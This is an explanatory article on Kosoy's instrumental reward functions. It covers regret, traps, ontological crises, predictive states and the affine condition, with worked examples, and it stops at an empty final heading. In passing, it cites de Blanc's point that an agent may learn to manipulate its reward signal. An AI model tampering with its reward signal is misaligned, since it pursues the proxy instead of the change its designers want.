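# Instrumental and semi-instrumental reward functions

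## Background: agents, rewards and what an agent can observe

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act by trying things out and collecting rewards. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the agent's task is to make the sum of these numbers large. An instrumental reward function scores the world by how it would respond to everything the agent could do, so nobody has to supply a list of physical objects first. A semi-instrumental reward function may also depend on the agent's past actions and observations.

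Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), defined instrumental and semi-instrumental reward functions in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). Kosoy's use of "instrumental" is unrelated to the philosophical one, in which a thing is instrumentally valuable when people want it as a means to something else.

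### Agents and decision processes

In each round, an agent picks an action from a finite set $A$, and its environment then returns an observation from a finite set $O$. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, $a_0o_0a_1o_1\dots$. A policy gives the probability of each next action for every possible history, so it can depend on everything the agent has done and observed, but on nothing else.

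An agent that runs forever could collect an infinite sum of rewards, which makes policies hard to compare. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, which reduces the weight of each successive round. If $r_n$ is the reward in round $n$, the total is $\sum_n \gamma^n r_n$. An agent that earns 1 in every round collects $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 when $\gamma = 0.999$. So $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of rounds the agent plans ahead, and multiplying the total by $1-\gamma$ gives an average reward per round.

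The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set $S$ of states, a reward for each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The agent sees which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation, which may carry little information about the state. The best it can do is keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state given the history.

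*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) gives a POMDP small enough to work out by hand. Five positions lie in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right with equal chance, and a move off either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end from anywhere. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, the agent knows the position exactly. The chance that the system is at the right-hand end is 1/2 after one or two floats and 3/8 after three or four, and it falls towards 1/5 with more floating. The agent sees only zeros while it floats, so what it knows about the position comes from remembering how many times it has floated since the reset.

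### Regret, learnability and traps

A learner starts out ignorant of its environment, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for making early mistakes. What matters is how much those mistakes cost in the long run. Regret measures this as the shortfall against a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start. Bayesian regret averages the shortfall over the learner's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns at the outset to the environments it might be in. Write $\zeta$ for the prior and $V_\mu^{\pi}(\gamma)$ for the expected reward per unit of time that policy $\pi$ earns in environment $\mu$. The Bayesian regret of a learner that follows policy $\pi_\gamma$ is then

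$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\zeta}\left[\max_{\pi} V_\mu^{\pi}(\gamma) - V_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}(\gamma)\right].$$

A machine has two levers (own example). One gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other gives nothing, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. It pulls the left lever once, and from then on it always pulls the lever that gives the reward. Half the time it misses a reward of 1 on the first pull, so its expected regret is 1/2 in total. Per unit of time that is $(1-\gamma)/2$, or 0.005 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0005 when $\gamma = 0.999$. A set of possible environments is learnable when some choice of policies makes the regret per unit of time tend to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, that is, as the agent plans further ahead.

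Now change one detail: the first pull jams the machine, and the agent must keep the lever it chose. Half the time it earns nothing for the rest of its existence while the reference agent earns 1 per round. The regret per unit of time is 1/2 for every $\gamma$, and no cleverness reduces it. An irreversible mistake of this sort is a trap. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, uses a nearly identical pair of environments to show that AIXI can have no regret bound at all. (AIXI is an idealised agent, due to Marcus Hutter, that considers every computable environment and favours the simpler ones. Some of those environments contain traps.)

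Theorems about regret therefore assume that there are no traps, usually by requiring that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption is plainly false in the real world, and Kosoy's counterexample is jumping off a cliff. Without it, however, even approximating the policy that does best on average over the prior is NP-hard, including for small sets of simple environments, so no fast general method is likely to exist.

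Bayesian regret treats ignorance about which environment is the true one differently from chance within an environment, and this matters a good deal for unobserved rewards. Suppose that a fair coin inside the jamming machine determines, after the first pull, which lever will give a reward. The learner's prospects are the same as before, but there is now only one possible environment, a machine with a coin in it. The reference agent knows this environment, including the coin, but not how the coin will land. It too expects 1/2 per round, so the regret is zero. Only ignorance about the environment contributes to regret, so moving uncertainty from one category to the other changes what counts as successful learning.

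### Caring about what one does not see

Regret bounds are central to the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that Kosoy set out in 2018 and surveyed again in 2023. Kosoy's MSc thesis is also a regret analysis. The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and Kosoy's main argument for such a theory resembles the case for theory in cryptography. With a mathematical model, a researcher can prove that a design pursues the intended goal, or at least support a precise conjecture, and the remaining doubt is then about the model's assumptions. Experiments alone leave it unclear whether a result will hold for larger systems and in unfamiliar situations.

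The programme takes AIXI as its starting point, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five key problems with it:

- Computational resource constraints: no computer can run AIXI.
- Frequentist guarantees: AIXI does well on average over its prior, which promises nothing about any particular environment.
- Value ontology: AIXI's goals concern only its own observations.
- Cartesian privilege: AIXI looks for simple descriptions of its own inputs, where a physicist would look for simple laws about particles or fields.
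- Descriptive agent theory: a theory of ideal agents gives little help in recognising real and imperfect ones.

Instrumental reward functions concern the third problem. Standard reinforcement learning, like AIXI, assumes that the reward is perceptible, meaning that the agent can compute it from its actions and observations so far. The reward may arrive through a special input channel, or the designer may supply a formula for it. But people care about many things they do not perceive. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually does not see the result when it happens, and she may never see it. Her reward is imperceptible, but she could in principle investigate it by travelling there and finding out how people are doing.

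An obvious way to make Alice's reward perceptible is to replace it in each round with the amount of good she expects to have done, given what she has seen. Her history determines that number, and Kosoy shows that the substitution leaves the expected total reward of every policy unchanged. However, it does not preserve regret. The reference agent in the new problem knows how the true environment will behave towards it, but it must still compute the reward as if it did not know which environment it was in. As with the coin in the machine, averaging has treated ignorance as chance. A learner could therefore reach zero regret by this standard while doing much worse than an agent that knew what helped.

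*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises two more objections. First, efficient learning needs assumptions about the reward, and an assumption that is natural for the number of lives saved may make little sense for Alice's running estimate of that number. Second, two agents with different senses have different observation spaces, with no natural common prior over both. If every goal is about the agent's own observations, it is hard even to state that two agents want the same thing.

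### Ontological crises

If rewards on observations are too narrow, a designer could define the reward on the world itself. The designer lists the possible states of the world, or the objects in it, and gives each arrangement a value. Such a list is called an ontology. But an agent that learns may replace the list.

De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to state in the agent's terms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not sharply defined objects and the basic description may not include them. The agent now predicts better, but its goal no longer refers to anything in its model, so it cannot plan until someone or something translates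 the goal.

In a well-known version of the puzzle, programmers tell an agent to make diamonds. The goal looks precise, because it can be defined as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and write the goal for a model in which carbon is a basic kind of thing. If they have also restricted the agent to hypotheses about universes built from such atoms, the simplest way left for it to explain evidence of nuclear physics is that a gigantic computer, made of basic atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the imaginary universe that houses the computer. If the programmers do let it adopt nuclear physics, it has to identify carbon again among protons and neutrons. "A nucleus with six protons" seems the sensible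 reading, but it leaves open whether the heavier isotope carbon-14 should count, and the original goal doesn't settle this because the programmers did not know about isotopes.

De Blanc proposed searching for a probabilistic map between the states of the old model and the new one that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible, then valuing each new state by the old states it maps to. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells, so the agent still wanted to be at the right end. This result is sensible, but the example is tiny,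 and de Blanc called the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies.

He also considered the solution used in standard reinforcement learning, which relies on the fact that an agent's possible observations stay the same when its physics changes. He rejected it because the designers want a change in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

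### States as predictions

Kosoy avoids the translation by using rewards that already have a meaning in every ontology. This requires a description of the world's condition that refers only to actions and observations but covers more than what the agent has seen. Kosoy calls this description the instrumental state. It consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action.

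The closest precursor to this idea is the predictive state representation, which Littman and colleagues introduced as an alternative to the hidden states of a POMDP. It is built from tests, which are sequences of actions paired with observations. The prediction for a test is the probability that those observations will appear, in order, if the agent takes those actions. They describe each test as "a kind of experiment" and remark that anyone who knew the outcome of every possible test would know everything about the system. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the predictions for all other tests.

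In the float-and-reset system, the probabilities of two tests can replace the belief over five positions, without referring to positions. The tests are "reset now and see 1" and "float once, then reset and see 1". Their probabilities are 1 and 1/2 just after a reset, 1/2 and 1/2 after one float, and 1/2 and 3/8 after another. Updating this pair requires a nonlinear rule. With linear rules, the paper's construction yields five tests, and its main theorem shows that the number of tests never has to exceed the number of states in the smallest POMDP for the same system.

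Predictive state representations resemble the instrumental state, but this is not a claim that one led to the other. Kosoy's 2019 account of related work does not mention them, and it describes the search behind it as very cursory. The two ideas also have different purposes. Littman and his co-authors wanted a compact state that a machine could learn from data, and they considered only prediction, not rewards. Their idea is still used for that purpose. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on models that learn to predict video and other data, presents its method as a neural form of predictive state representation.

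Baisero and Amato (2021) studied what happens when rewards are added, in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*. They proved that even complete predictions about observations can fail to determine the reward. A reward on the hidden states of a POMDP has an exact linear counterpart in the predictive representation only if it is a weighted sum of test probabilities, with the same weights in every state. Kosoy's definition of an instrumental reward imposes a very similar restriction. A non-trivial number of the POMDPs in a well-known public collection violate Baisero and Amato's condition, and in such cases even the best linear approximation of the reward can turn the task into a different one.

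Their main illustration is an agent that moves back and forth along a corridor of five cells, picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. It receives a reward for each pick-up and each delivery. There are ten states, since the agent may be in any cell with or without a load. Five tests are enough to predict everything the agent will observe, because the load doesn't affect its observations. But the reward depends on the load, so no function of the predictions can reproduce it. An agent that remembers which end it visited last can tell whether it is carrying a load, but the predictions cover only future observations.

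## Two states that no experiment can tell apart

When a designer attaches an imperceptible reward to the hidden states of a POMDP, the agent cannot always learn which actions lead to the good states. Kosoy shows this with a very small example in which the agent knows the value of every state and cannot make an irreversible mistake.

### One observation, two hypotheses

There are three states, $s_0$, $s_-$ and $s_+$, with rewards 1/2, 0 and 1. The agent starts in $s_0$. It has two actions, $a_-$ and $a_+$, and it receives the same blank observation whatever happens. It knows all of this. It doesn't know which of two transition rules is the true one:

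- Under $T_+$, action $a_+$ leads to $s_+$ and action $a_-$ leads to $s_-$, from any state.
- Under $T_-$, action $a_+$ leads to $s_-$ and action $a_-$ leads to $s_+$, from any state.

This is roughly the two-lever machine from the previous section, except that the winnings now drop into a sealed box. One lever still pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and both keep working forever.

Suppose the agent initially gives each rule a probability of 1/2. After any history $h$ it should update by Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted the observations. Both rules predict a row of blanks with certainty, so

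$$P(T_+\mid h)=\frac{1\cdot\tfrac12}{1\cdot\tfrac12+1\cdot\tfrac12}=\tfrac12 .$$

A million rounds of experience leave the agent exactly where it began, and no cleverer choice of actions would change this.

The environment has no trap that could explain this. The agent can never return to $s_0$, but every first action leaves $s_0$, so the agent loses nothing that a better choice could have kept. From then on, $s_+$ is always one move away. A wrong action loses only one round's reward, and the agent can still choose correctly in the next round.

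Now take a discount factor of 0.9. The starting state contributes 1/2, and all later rounds together have a weight of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=9$. An agent that knew the true rule would reach $s_+$ at once and stay there, for a total of 9.5. For a learner, each action earns 1 under one rule and 0 under the other. Its totals under the two rules therefore always add up to 10, and every policy averages 5:

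| Policy | Total if $T_+$ is true | Total if $T_-$ is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_+$ | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Always $a_-$ | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Alternate, starting with $a_+$ | 5.24 | 4.76 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin each round | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Know the true rule | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The Bayesian regret is 4.5 in total, or 0.45 per unit of time. For a general discount factor $\gamma$, the regret per unit of time is $\gamma/2$, which is 0.495 at $\gamma=0.99$ and tends to 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The machine that jams on the first pull has the same limit. A rule against traps would have excluded that machine, but it doesn't exclude this problem, because the loss here comes from continuing to choose blindly.

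The even prior simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on it. If the agent gives the likelier rule a probability $p$, its best policy is to bet on that rule forever, and its regret per unit of time is $\gamma(1-p)$. With $p=0.9$, this tends to 0.1 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The regret is smaller than under the even prior, but it never goes away, because nothing the agent sees can change $p$. In a monitored decision process, a separate mechanism controls when the agent sees its reward, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) would class a problem like this one as unsolvable.

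Not knowing the rule hurts the agent here only because the two rules call for opposite actions. Suppose instead that $a_+$ leads to $s_+$ under both rules, and that the rules disagree only about whether $a_-$ leads to $s_-$ or back to $s_0$ (own example). The agent still never finds out which rule is true, but it can always choose $a_+$ and have no regret. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) generalizes this point by comparing an agent that has only its observations with one that sees the full state. The first agent loses nothing exactly when one action is best in every state it considers possible. When the best actions conflict and the loss from choosing wrongly doesn't shrink to zero, there is an "irreducible regret" that a more accurate representation of the world cannot remove.

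### Putting the expected reward in its place

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, as in Alice's case, is standard in planning. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling et al., 1998) uses it to turn a POMDP into a fully observed problem whose states are the agent's beliefs. If the agent assigns probability $b(s)$ to each state $s$, its reward for action $a$ becomes $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$.

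One of their examples has four cells in a row, and the agent can recognise only the third, which is the goal. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the other three cells. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, the probability it assigns to being in the right-hand cell rises from 0.333 to 0.45, and after a second such move to 0.736. If that cell gave a reward of 1 and the others gave 0, the agent's expected reward would rise through the same three values, although it never sees a reward.

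Kaelbling et al. concede that this looks strange, because the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world. The beliefs are then the true probabilities, the new reward is the true expected reward, and a policy optimal for the new problem is optimal for the old one. This is a good answer for planning, but a learner doesn't yet have the correct model and has to find it.

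Kosoy therefore considers a version for learners, which averages over the hypotheses as well as the states. The "perceived effective reward" is

$$ER(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s)\mid h\right],$$

where $s$ is the current state and the expectation covers everything that the agent doesn't know after history $h$. Every policy keeps its expected total, because in each round averaging a conditional expectation gives back the ordinary expectation.

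In the three-state example with an even prior, $ER$ is 1/2 after every history. Every policy still gets 5, which is correct. But the best total for an agent that knows the true rule has changed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{T}\sum_n\gamma^n ER\Big]=\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}=5,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{T}\sum_n\gamma^n R\Big]=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=9.5 .$$

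With $ER$ as the reward, the learner and the reference agent both score 5, so the regret is zero. The learner has learned nothing and does no better than before.

The missing 4.5 comes from errors in $ER$ that cancel for the learner but not for the reference agent. After the first round, a policy of always choosing $a_+$ actually earns 1 per round under $T_+$ and 0 under $T_-$, while $ER$ is 1/2 under both. So $ER$ is too low by 1/2 under $T_+$ and too high by 1/2 under $T_-$, and the errors cancel in the average. They cancel for any policy that acts the same way under both rules, and a learner that sees only blanks must act this way. The reference agent chooses $a_+$ under $T_+$ and $a_-$ under $T_-$, so it actually earns 1 per round under both rules, and $ER$ is too low by 1/2 in both cases. Over the later rounds, which have a total weight of 9, this error adds up to 4.5.

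The same problem arises with a lopsided prior, where $ER$ is not constant. If the agent assigns $T_+$ a probability of 0.9, then $ER$ is 0.9 after $a_+$ and 0.1 after $a_-$. Both the learner and the reference agent now do best by always choosing $a_+$, for a total of 8.6. The learner again has no regret when measured by $ER$, but its hidden reward falls short of 9.5 by 0.9 on average, because one time in ten it spends its whole existence in the worthless state.

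Some information would help the learner, but it wouldn't fully correct the standard of comparison. Suppose the agent has a third action, "inspect", which leaves the state unchanged and shows the agent which state it is in (own example, again with an even prior and $\gamma=0.9$). A reference agent that knows that $T_+$ is true moves to $s_+$ and can collect 9.5 by the hidden reward. By $ER$, it gets only 1/2 on arrival and keeps getting 1/2 until it inspects a state that it already knows is good. Even if it inspects immediately, its total is 9.05.

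The same three-action example illustrates why assumptions about the original reward may not carry over. Many learning methods rely on the reward being a function of the current state. The hidden reward is such a function, since $s_+$ is always worth 1, but the expected reward isn't, since $s_+$ is worth 1/2 before an inspection and 1 after it. Treating the agent's whole belief as the state, as in planning, restores the property but creates a continuum of states, and Kaelbling et al. note that such problems are very difficult to solve in general. Kosoy makes the related point that the substitution turns a simple reward into a complicated one, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation if it doesn't exploit the new reward's special form.

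Comparing the goals of different agents also becomes harder. In the original example, with blank observations and an even prior, a second agent might have the opposite preference, so that $s_-$ is worth 1 and $s_+$ is worth 0 (own example). Its expected reward is also 1/2 after every history. The two agents want opposite things but have identical reward functions, and so does a third agent that values both states equally at 1/2. Conversely, if two agents both want $s_+$ but only one of them can inspect, their expected rewards are functions of different kinds of history.

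### Imperceptible and unobservable rewards

Kosoy attributes the failure to the reward being "not only imperceptible but entirely unobservable", meaning that no experiment gives any information about whether the agent earned 0 or 1 in any round after the first. Alice, by contrast, could check on the people she wants to help. Kosoy compares the example to one in which Alice instead values some Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to how the rest of the world behaves.

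Whether a reward is unobservable depends on what the agent can do and see. Adding the "inspect" action leaves the three states and their values unchanged, but it makes the reward imperceptible rather than unobservable, so the learning problem becomes easy. The agent can choose $a_+$, inspect, and then keep going to the good state. Half the time it starts with the wrong action and misses a reward of 1 in each of two rounds. Its total expected regret is therefore less than 1, however far ahead it plans, and its regret per unit of time tends to zero.

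Learning theorists have found much the same boundary in POMDPs. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) studies an agent in nearly the same position as Kosoy's. It knows the reward of each hidden state but not the transition rule, and it usually doesn't see the reward it has earned. Its total regret can still grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because it can learn the rule from other observations. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) describes a common assumption behind such results, called the revealing condition, which requires observations to carry some information about the hidden states. Without it, the number of samples needed to learn can grow exponentially in the worst case. Kosoy's example is harder still, because its only possible observation carries no information, so more samples don't help.

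Kosoy's remedy is to restrict the reward by attaching it to instrumental states, which differ only where some interaction could reveal the difference. The names $s_-$ and $s_+$ are "just abstract labels in a model", and the example goes wrong by giving them different values when there is no observable difference between them. One could instead restrict the environment by assuming that observations are revealing, but this requires observations to give information about hidden states in general, including differences that have no bearing on the reward.

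This excludes some preferences that people may have, and Kosoy later readmits unobservable rewards for one purpose, giving up learnability to do so. In the example, every course of action from $s_0$, $s_-$ or $s_+$ produces blanks forever, so all three have the same instrumental state and must have the same value. Once the agent can inspect, at least one action has different results in the three states, and a reward function may again value $s_+$ above the others.

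## A box with a shuttered window: instrumental reward functions defined

Kosoy illustrates instrumental rewards with Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible. Clippy is outside a closed box that contains scrap metal, some mechanical manipulators and a few mice. Levers on the outside control the manipulators, which can bend the metal into shape, while the mice run around and wreck things. Pulling the levers also makes sounds, which give Clippy incomplete information about what is happening inside. The box has a glass window behind a shutter, and Clippy can open the shutter to see what is inside at that moment. However, the levers don't control the manipulators while the shutter is open, and opening it makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin whatever they have made.

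To make paperclips and keep them, Clippy has to leave the shutter closed most of the time, and then it can't see whether it has any. This makes its reward imperceptible but not unobservable, because Clippy can occasionally open the shutter to learn which lever pulls tend to produce clips, then repeat those pulls with the shutter closed.

A reward for "the number of paperclips in the box" would need an ontology that contains paperclips. Kosoy instead bases the reward on how the box would respond to Clippy, such as the probability that Clippy would see a clip if it opened the shutter now. This probability has a value in every round, even when the shutter stays closed. The instrumental state consists of all such probabilities.

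### Building the instrumental state

Suppose first that only one step remains. A state then consists of one probability distribution over observations for each action. For example, opening the shutter might reveal a clip with probability 0.8, and pulling a lever might produce a click with probability 0.3. Neither probability restricts the other, because Clippy can take only one action in that step.

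With two steps left, the state must also include what would follow each action and observation. If Clippy pulls the lever, the probability of then seeing a clip might be 0.9 after a click and 0.2 after silence. So for each action, a two-step state has a distribution over observations and, for each observation that can occur, a one-step state. Three-step states are built from two-step states in the same way, and so on. The recursion starts with no steps left, when there is nothing to predict and so only one state.

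Kosoy arranges these numbers so that mixing two states means averaging their numbers. To make this work, Kosoy multiplies each later probability by the probability of getting that far. Suppose that in state $x$ the lever clicks with probability 0.9, and a clip always follows a click (own example). In state $y$ the lever clicks with probability 0.1, and a clip never follows a click. A box that is equally likely to be in either state clicks with probability 0.5. A click is evidence for $x$, so the probability of a clip after a click is 0.9, not the 0.5 given by averaging 1 and 0. With Kosoy's method, the numbers for "click" and "click, then clip" are 0.9 and 0.9 in state $x$, and 0.1 and 0 in state $y$. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.45, and dividing the second by the first gives the correct 0.9.

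In symbols, if $\mathrm{IS}_n$ is the set of $n$-step states, then $\mathrm{IS}_0$ is a single point and

$$\mathrm{IS}_{n+1}=\prod_{a\in A}\Big\{(\lambda_{ao},\,\lambda_{ao}\theta_{ao})_{o\in O}\;:\;\lambda_{ao}\ge 0,\ \sum_{o}\lambda_{ao}=1,\ \theta_{ao}\in \mathrm{IS}_n\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda_{ao}$ is the probability of observing $o$ after taking action $a$, and $\theta_{ao}$ is the state that follows. With two actions and two observations, a one-step state takes 2 numbers to specify, a two-step state takes 10, and a three-step state takes 42. Such a state would be too large to write out for a realistic environment, but the definition only specifies what a reward function may depend on.

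For an infinite future, Kosoy uses a sequence that contains an $n$-step state for every $n$, where dropping the last step of each state gives the state before it. The set of these sequences is $\mathrm{IS}_\omega$. Each point in $\mathrm{IS}_\omega$ describes how the world would respond to the agent forever, so it is a complete stochastic environment. After the agent acts and observes something, the rest of the environment is again a point in $\mathrm{IS}_\omega$, which is the world's new instrumental state.

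Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, describe a nearly identical object. They list the probabilities of all tests in one infinite vector. For any sequence of actions, the probabilities of all possible observation sequences must add up to 1, and the probability of the observations up to some round can't depend on later actions. Adding a row for every history $h$ turns the vector into a matrix, and the first row determines all the others, because the probability of a test $t$ after $h$ is $p(t\mid h)=p(ht)/p(h)$. An instrumental state contains the same information as one row. Singh and colleagues regard this matrix as the system itself, since any model of the system is a way of generating the matrix. They also cite Jaeger's example of a system whose matrix has rank 3 but which no POMDP with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. A reward on instrumental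 states therefore applies even to some worlds that no finite list of hidden states can describe.

### When two states are the same

Two instrumental states are equal exactly when every policy produces the same distribution of histories from both. Kosoy proves this one step at a time. The distributions for policies that begin with action $a$ determine the probability of each observation after $a$, and comparing different continuations determines the states that follow. If the distributions match for every policy, the two states contain the same numbers at every step.

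So whenever two states differ, some experiment can distinguish them, though perhaps only statistically. If one box shows a clip with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6, opening each once gives very little evidence about which is which. An agent would need many boxes in each state, or some way to restore the state after each test.

A mixture of states can also represent uncertainty about which state the agent is in. Suppose a lottery puts the agent in state $\theta$ with probability $\lambda$ and in state $\theta'$ otherwise, and the agent doesn't learn which. Under any policy, the distribution of histories is the corresponding average of the distributions from $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Kosoy proves that the state $\lambda\theta+(1-\lambda)\theta'$ gives this same distribution. The probabilities can also be the agent's beliefs instead of the odds of an actual lottery. An agent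 that gives $\theta$ a probability of 0.9 and $\theta'$ a probability of 0.1 makes the same predictions as one that is certain of being in the state $0.9\theta+0.1\theta'$.

### A box with two tests

A simpler box shows how this restricts rewards (own example). The agent can open the shutter and look for a clip, or it can shake the box and listen for a rattle. Either test ruins the contents, so the agent can run only one, and after that it observes nothing of interest whatever it does. Let $p$ be the probability that opening the shutter shows a clip, and $q$ the probability that shaking the box produces a rattle. Since everything after the test is the same in all cases, the pair $(p,q)$ is the whole instrumental state. Each number can take any value from 0 to 1, so the states form a unit square.

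At the corners, both results are certain. A box at $(1,1)$ contains a loose clip, which the agent would see if it looked and hear if it shook the box. A box at $(1,0)$ contains a clip that is wedged in place and doesn't rattle. A box at $(0,1)$ contains no clip, only a loose screw that rattles, and a box at $(0,0)$ is empty.

Suppose there are two shipments of boxes. In the first, half the boxes contain a wedged clip and half contain a loose screw. In the second, half contain a loose clip and half are empty. In both shipments, half the boxes the agent opens show a clip, and half the boxes it shakes rattle. A random box from either shipment is therefore in the same instrumental state, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the agent can't find out which shipment the box came from under any policy.

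The same square appears in the foundations of physics. Koberinski and Müller (2017), in *Quantum theory as a principle theory*, use it to introduce generalised probabilistic theories, which describe physical systems purely by the probabilities of measurement results. They imagine a particle that can undergo either of two yes-or-no measurements. The centre of its square is an even mixture of either pair of opposite corners. They call this a sign that the particle is not classical, because a classical mixture breaks down into definite alternatives in only one way.

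Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Probabilistic Theories*, get the same effect as the boxes from two ordinary coins. An observer who can read both coins together can easily distinguish an even mixture of heads-heads and tails-tails from an even mixture of heads-tails and tails-heads. If the observer can only measure the coins individually, both mixtures give heads half the time on either coin, so they count as the same state. This restriction on measurement makes the coins look non-classical.

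Likewise, an agent that could run both tests on one box would soon tell the shipments apart. The state would then have to include the probabilities of the four combined results. The possible states would form a tetrahedron, where every point is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way. In Kosoy's general setting, this uniqueness holds when the agent has only one action and thus no choice of tests. Each $n$-step state is then a probability distribution over sequences of $n$ observations.

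### The affine condition

Kosoy's first definition is short: an instrumental reward function is a continuous affine function from $\mathrm{IS}_\omega$ to the real numbers. (A semi-instrumental one may depend on the history too.) A function $R$ is affine if, for any two states and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$R(\lambda\theta+(1-\lambda)\theta')=\lambda R(\theta)+(1-\lambda)R(\theta').$$

On the square, the affine functions are those of the form $a+bp+cq$.

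The argument for this condition uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency requirements ranks them by expected value. A lottery between two states should therefore be worth the probability-weighted average of their values. No observation can distinguish this lottery from the corresponding mixed state, so if the mixed state had any other value, the reward would again depend on something unobservable.

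The product $pq$ fails the test, although it seems a sensible reward for an agent that wants a box that both contains a clip and rattles. The product is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other corners. The state $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is an even mixture of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose average value is 0. It is also an even mixture of $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, whose average value is 1/2. The formula itself gives 1/4, so the agent would have three candidate values for one state.

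An affine function has to give the centre of the square the same value whichever pair of corners it comes from:

$$\tfrac12R(1,1)+\tfrac12R(0,0)=R(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=\tfrac12R(1,0)+\tfrac12R(0,1).$$

Multiplying by 2 gives the corner equation,

$$R(1,1)+R(0,0)=R(1,0)+R(0,1).$$

A designer can therefore choose the values of three corners freely, and the fourth follows. Conversely, any four values that satisfy the equation extend to exactly one affine function on the square. This makes it easy to check a proposed reward:

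| What the agent values | $R(1,1)$ | $R(0,0)$ | $R(1,0)$ | $R(0,1)$ | Sums of opposite corners | Affine extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| A clip and a rattle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | No |
| At least one of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | No |
| Exactly one of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 2 | No |
| A clip at 0.5, a rattle at 0.3, and 0.2 regardless | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 and 1.2 | Yes |

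The three rewards that fail all depend on how the two results are paired within a single box, which the agent can't find out.

Baisero and Amato's condition for carrying a reward over from hidden states to predictions leads to the same equation. The hidden states here are the four kinds of box, in the order of the table. "Open and see a clip" succeeds with probabilities $(1,0,1,0)$, "shake and hear a rattle" with probabilities $(1,0,0,1)$, and a test that can't fail with probabilities $(1,1,1,1)$. A reward carries over exactly if its four values are a weighted sum of these three lists, which is true exactly when the values satisfy the corner equation. Baisero and Amato also show that every reward carries over when there are as many independent tests as hidden states. Here there are three tests and four states, so one constraint remains.

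An agent with many boxes from one shipment could measure $pq$ by opening some, shaking others and multiplying the two frequencies, but the result would be a property of the shipment, not of any box in it. For the shipment of wedged clips and loose screws, the result is 1/4, although no box in that shipment has both a clip and a rattle.

The condition rules out some sensible preferences. It makes sense to want a box that both contains a clip and rattles, and the two shipments differ greatly in this respect, since half the boxes in the second do both and none in the first do. But an instrumental reward can't express this preference as long as the agent can run only one of the two tests on each box. If the agent gains a way to run both on the same box, the state space then includes the missing dimension, and an instrumental reward can express the preference.

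The other possible objection is to expected value itself. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy treats the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as evidence for expected utility rather than conclusive proof, and puts more weight on the theories built on expected utility, such as control theory and game theory. Kosoy's later work on infra-Bayesianism, an approach to environments that no hypothesis describes exactly, replaces the ordinary expectation with a non-linear rule. Kosoy notes that even this can be reformulated in terms of expected utility, as a game against an adversary. Someone who rejects averaging over lotteries has no reason to accept the affine condition, but would also need a different theory of learning that fits whatever replaces expected value.

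### A light that will turn red one day

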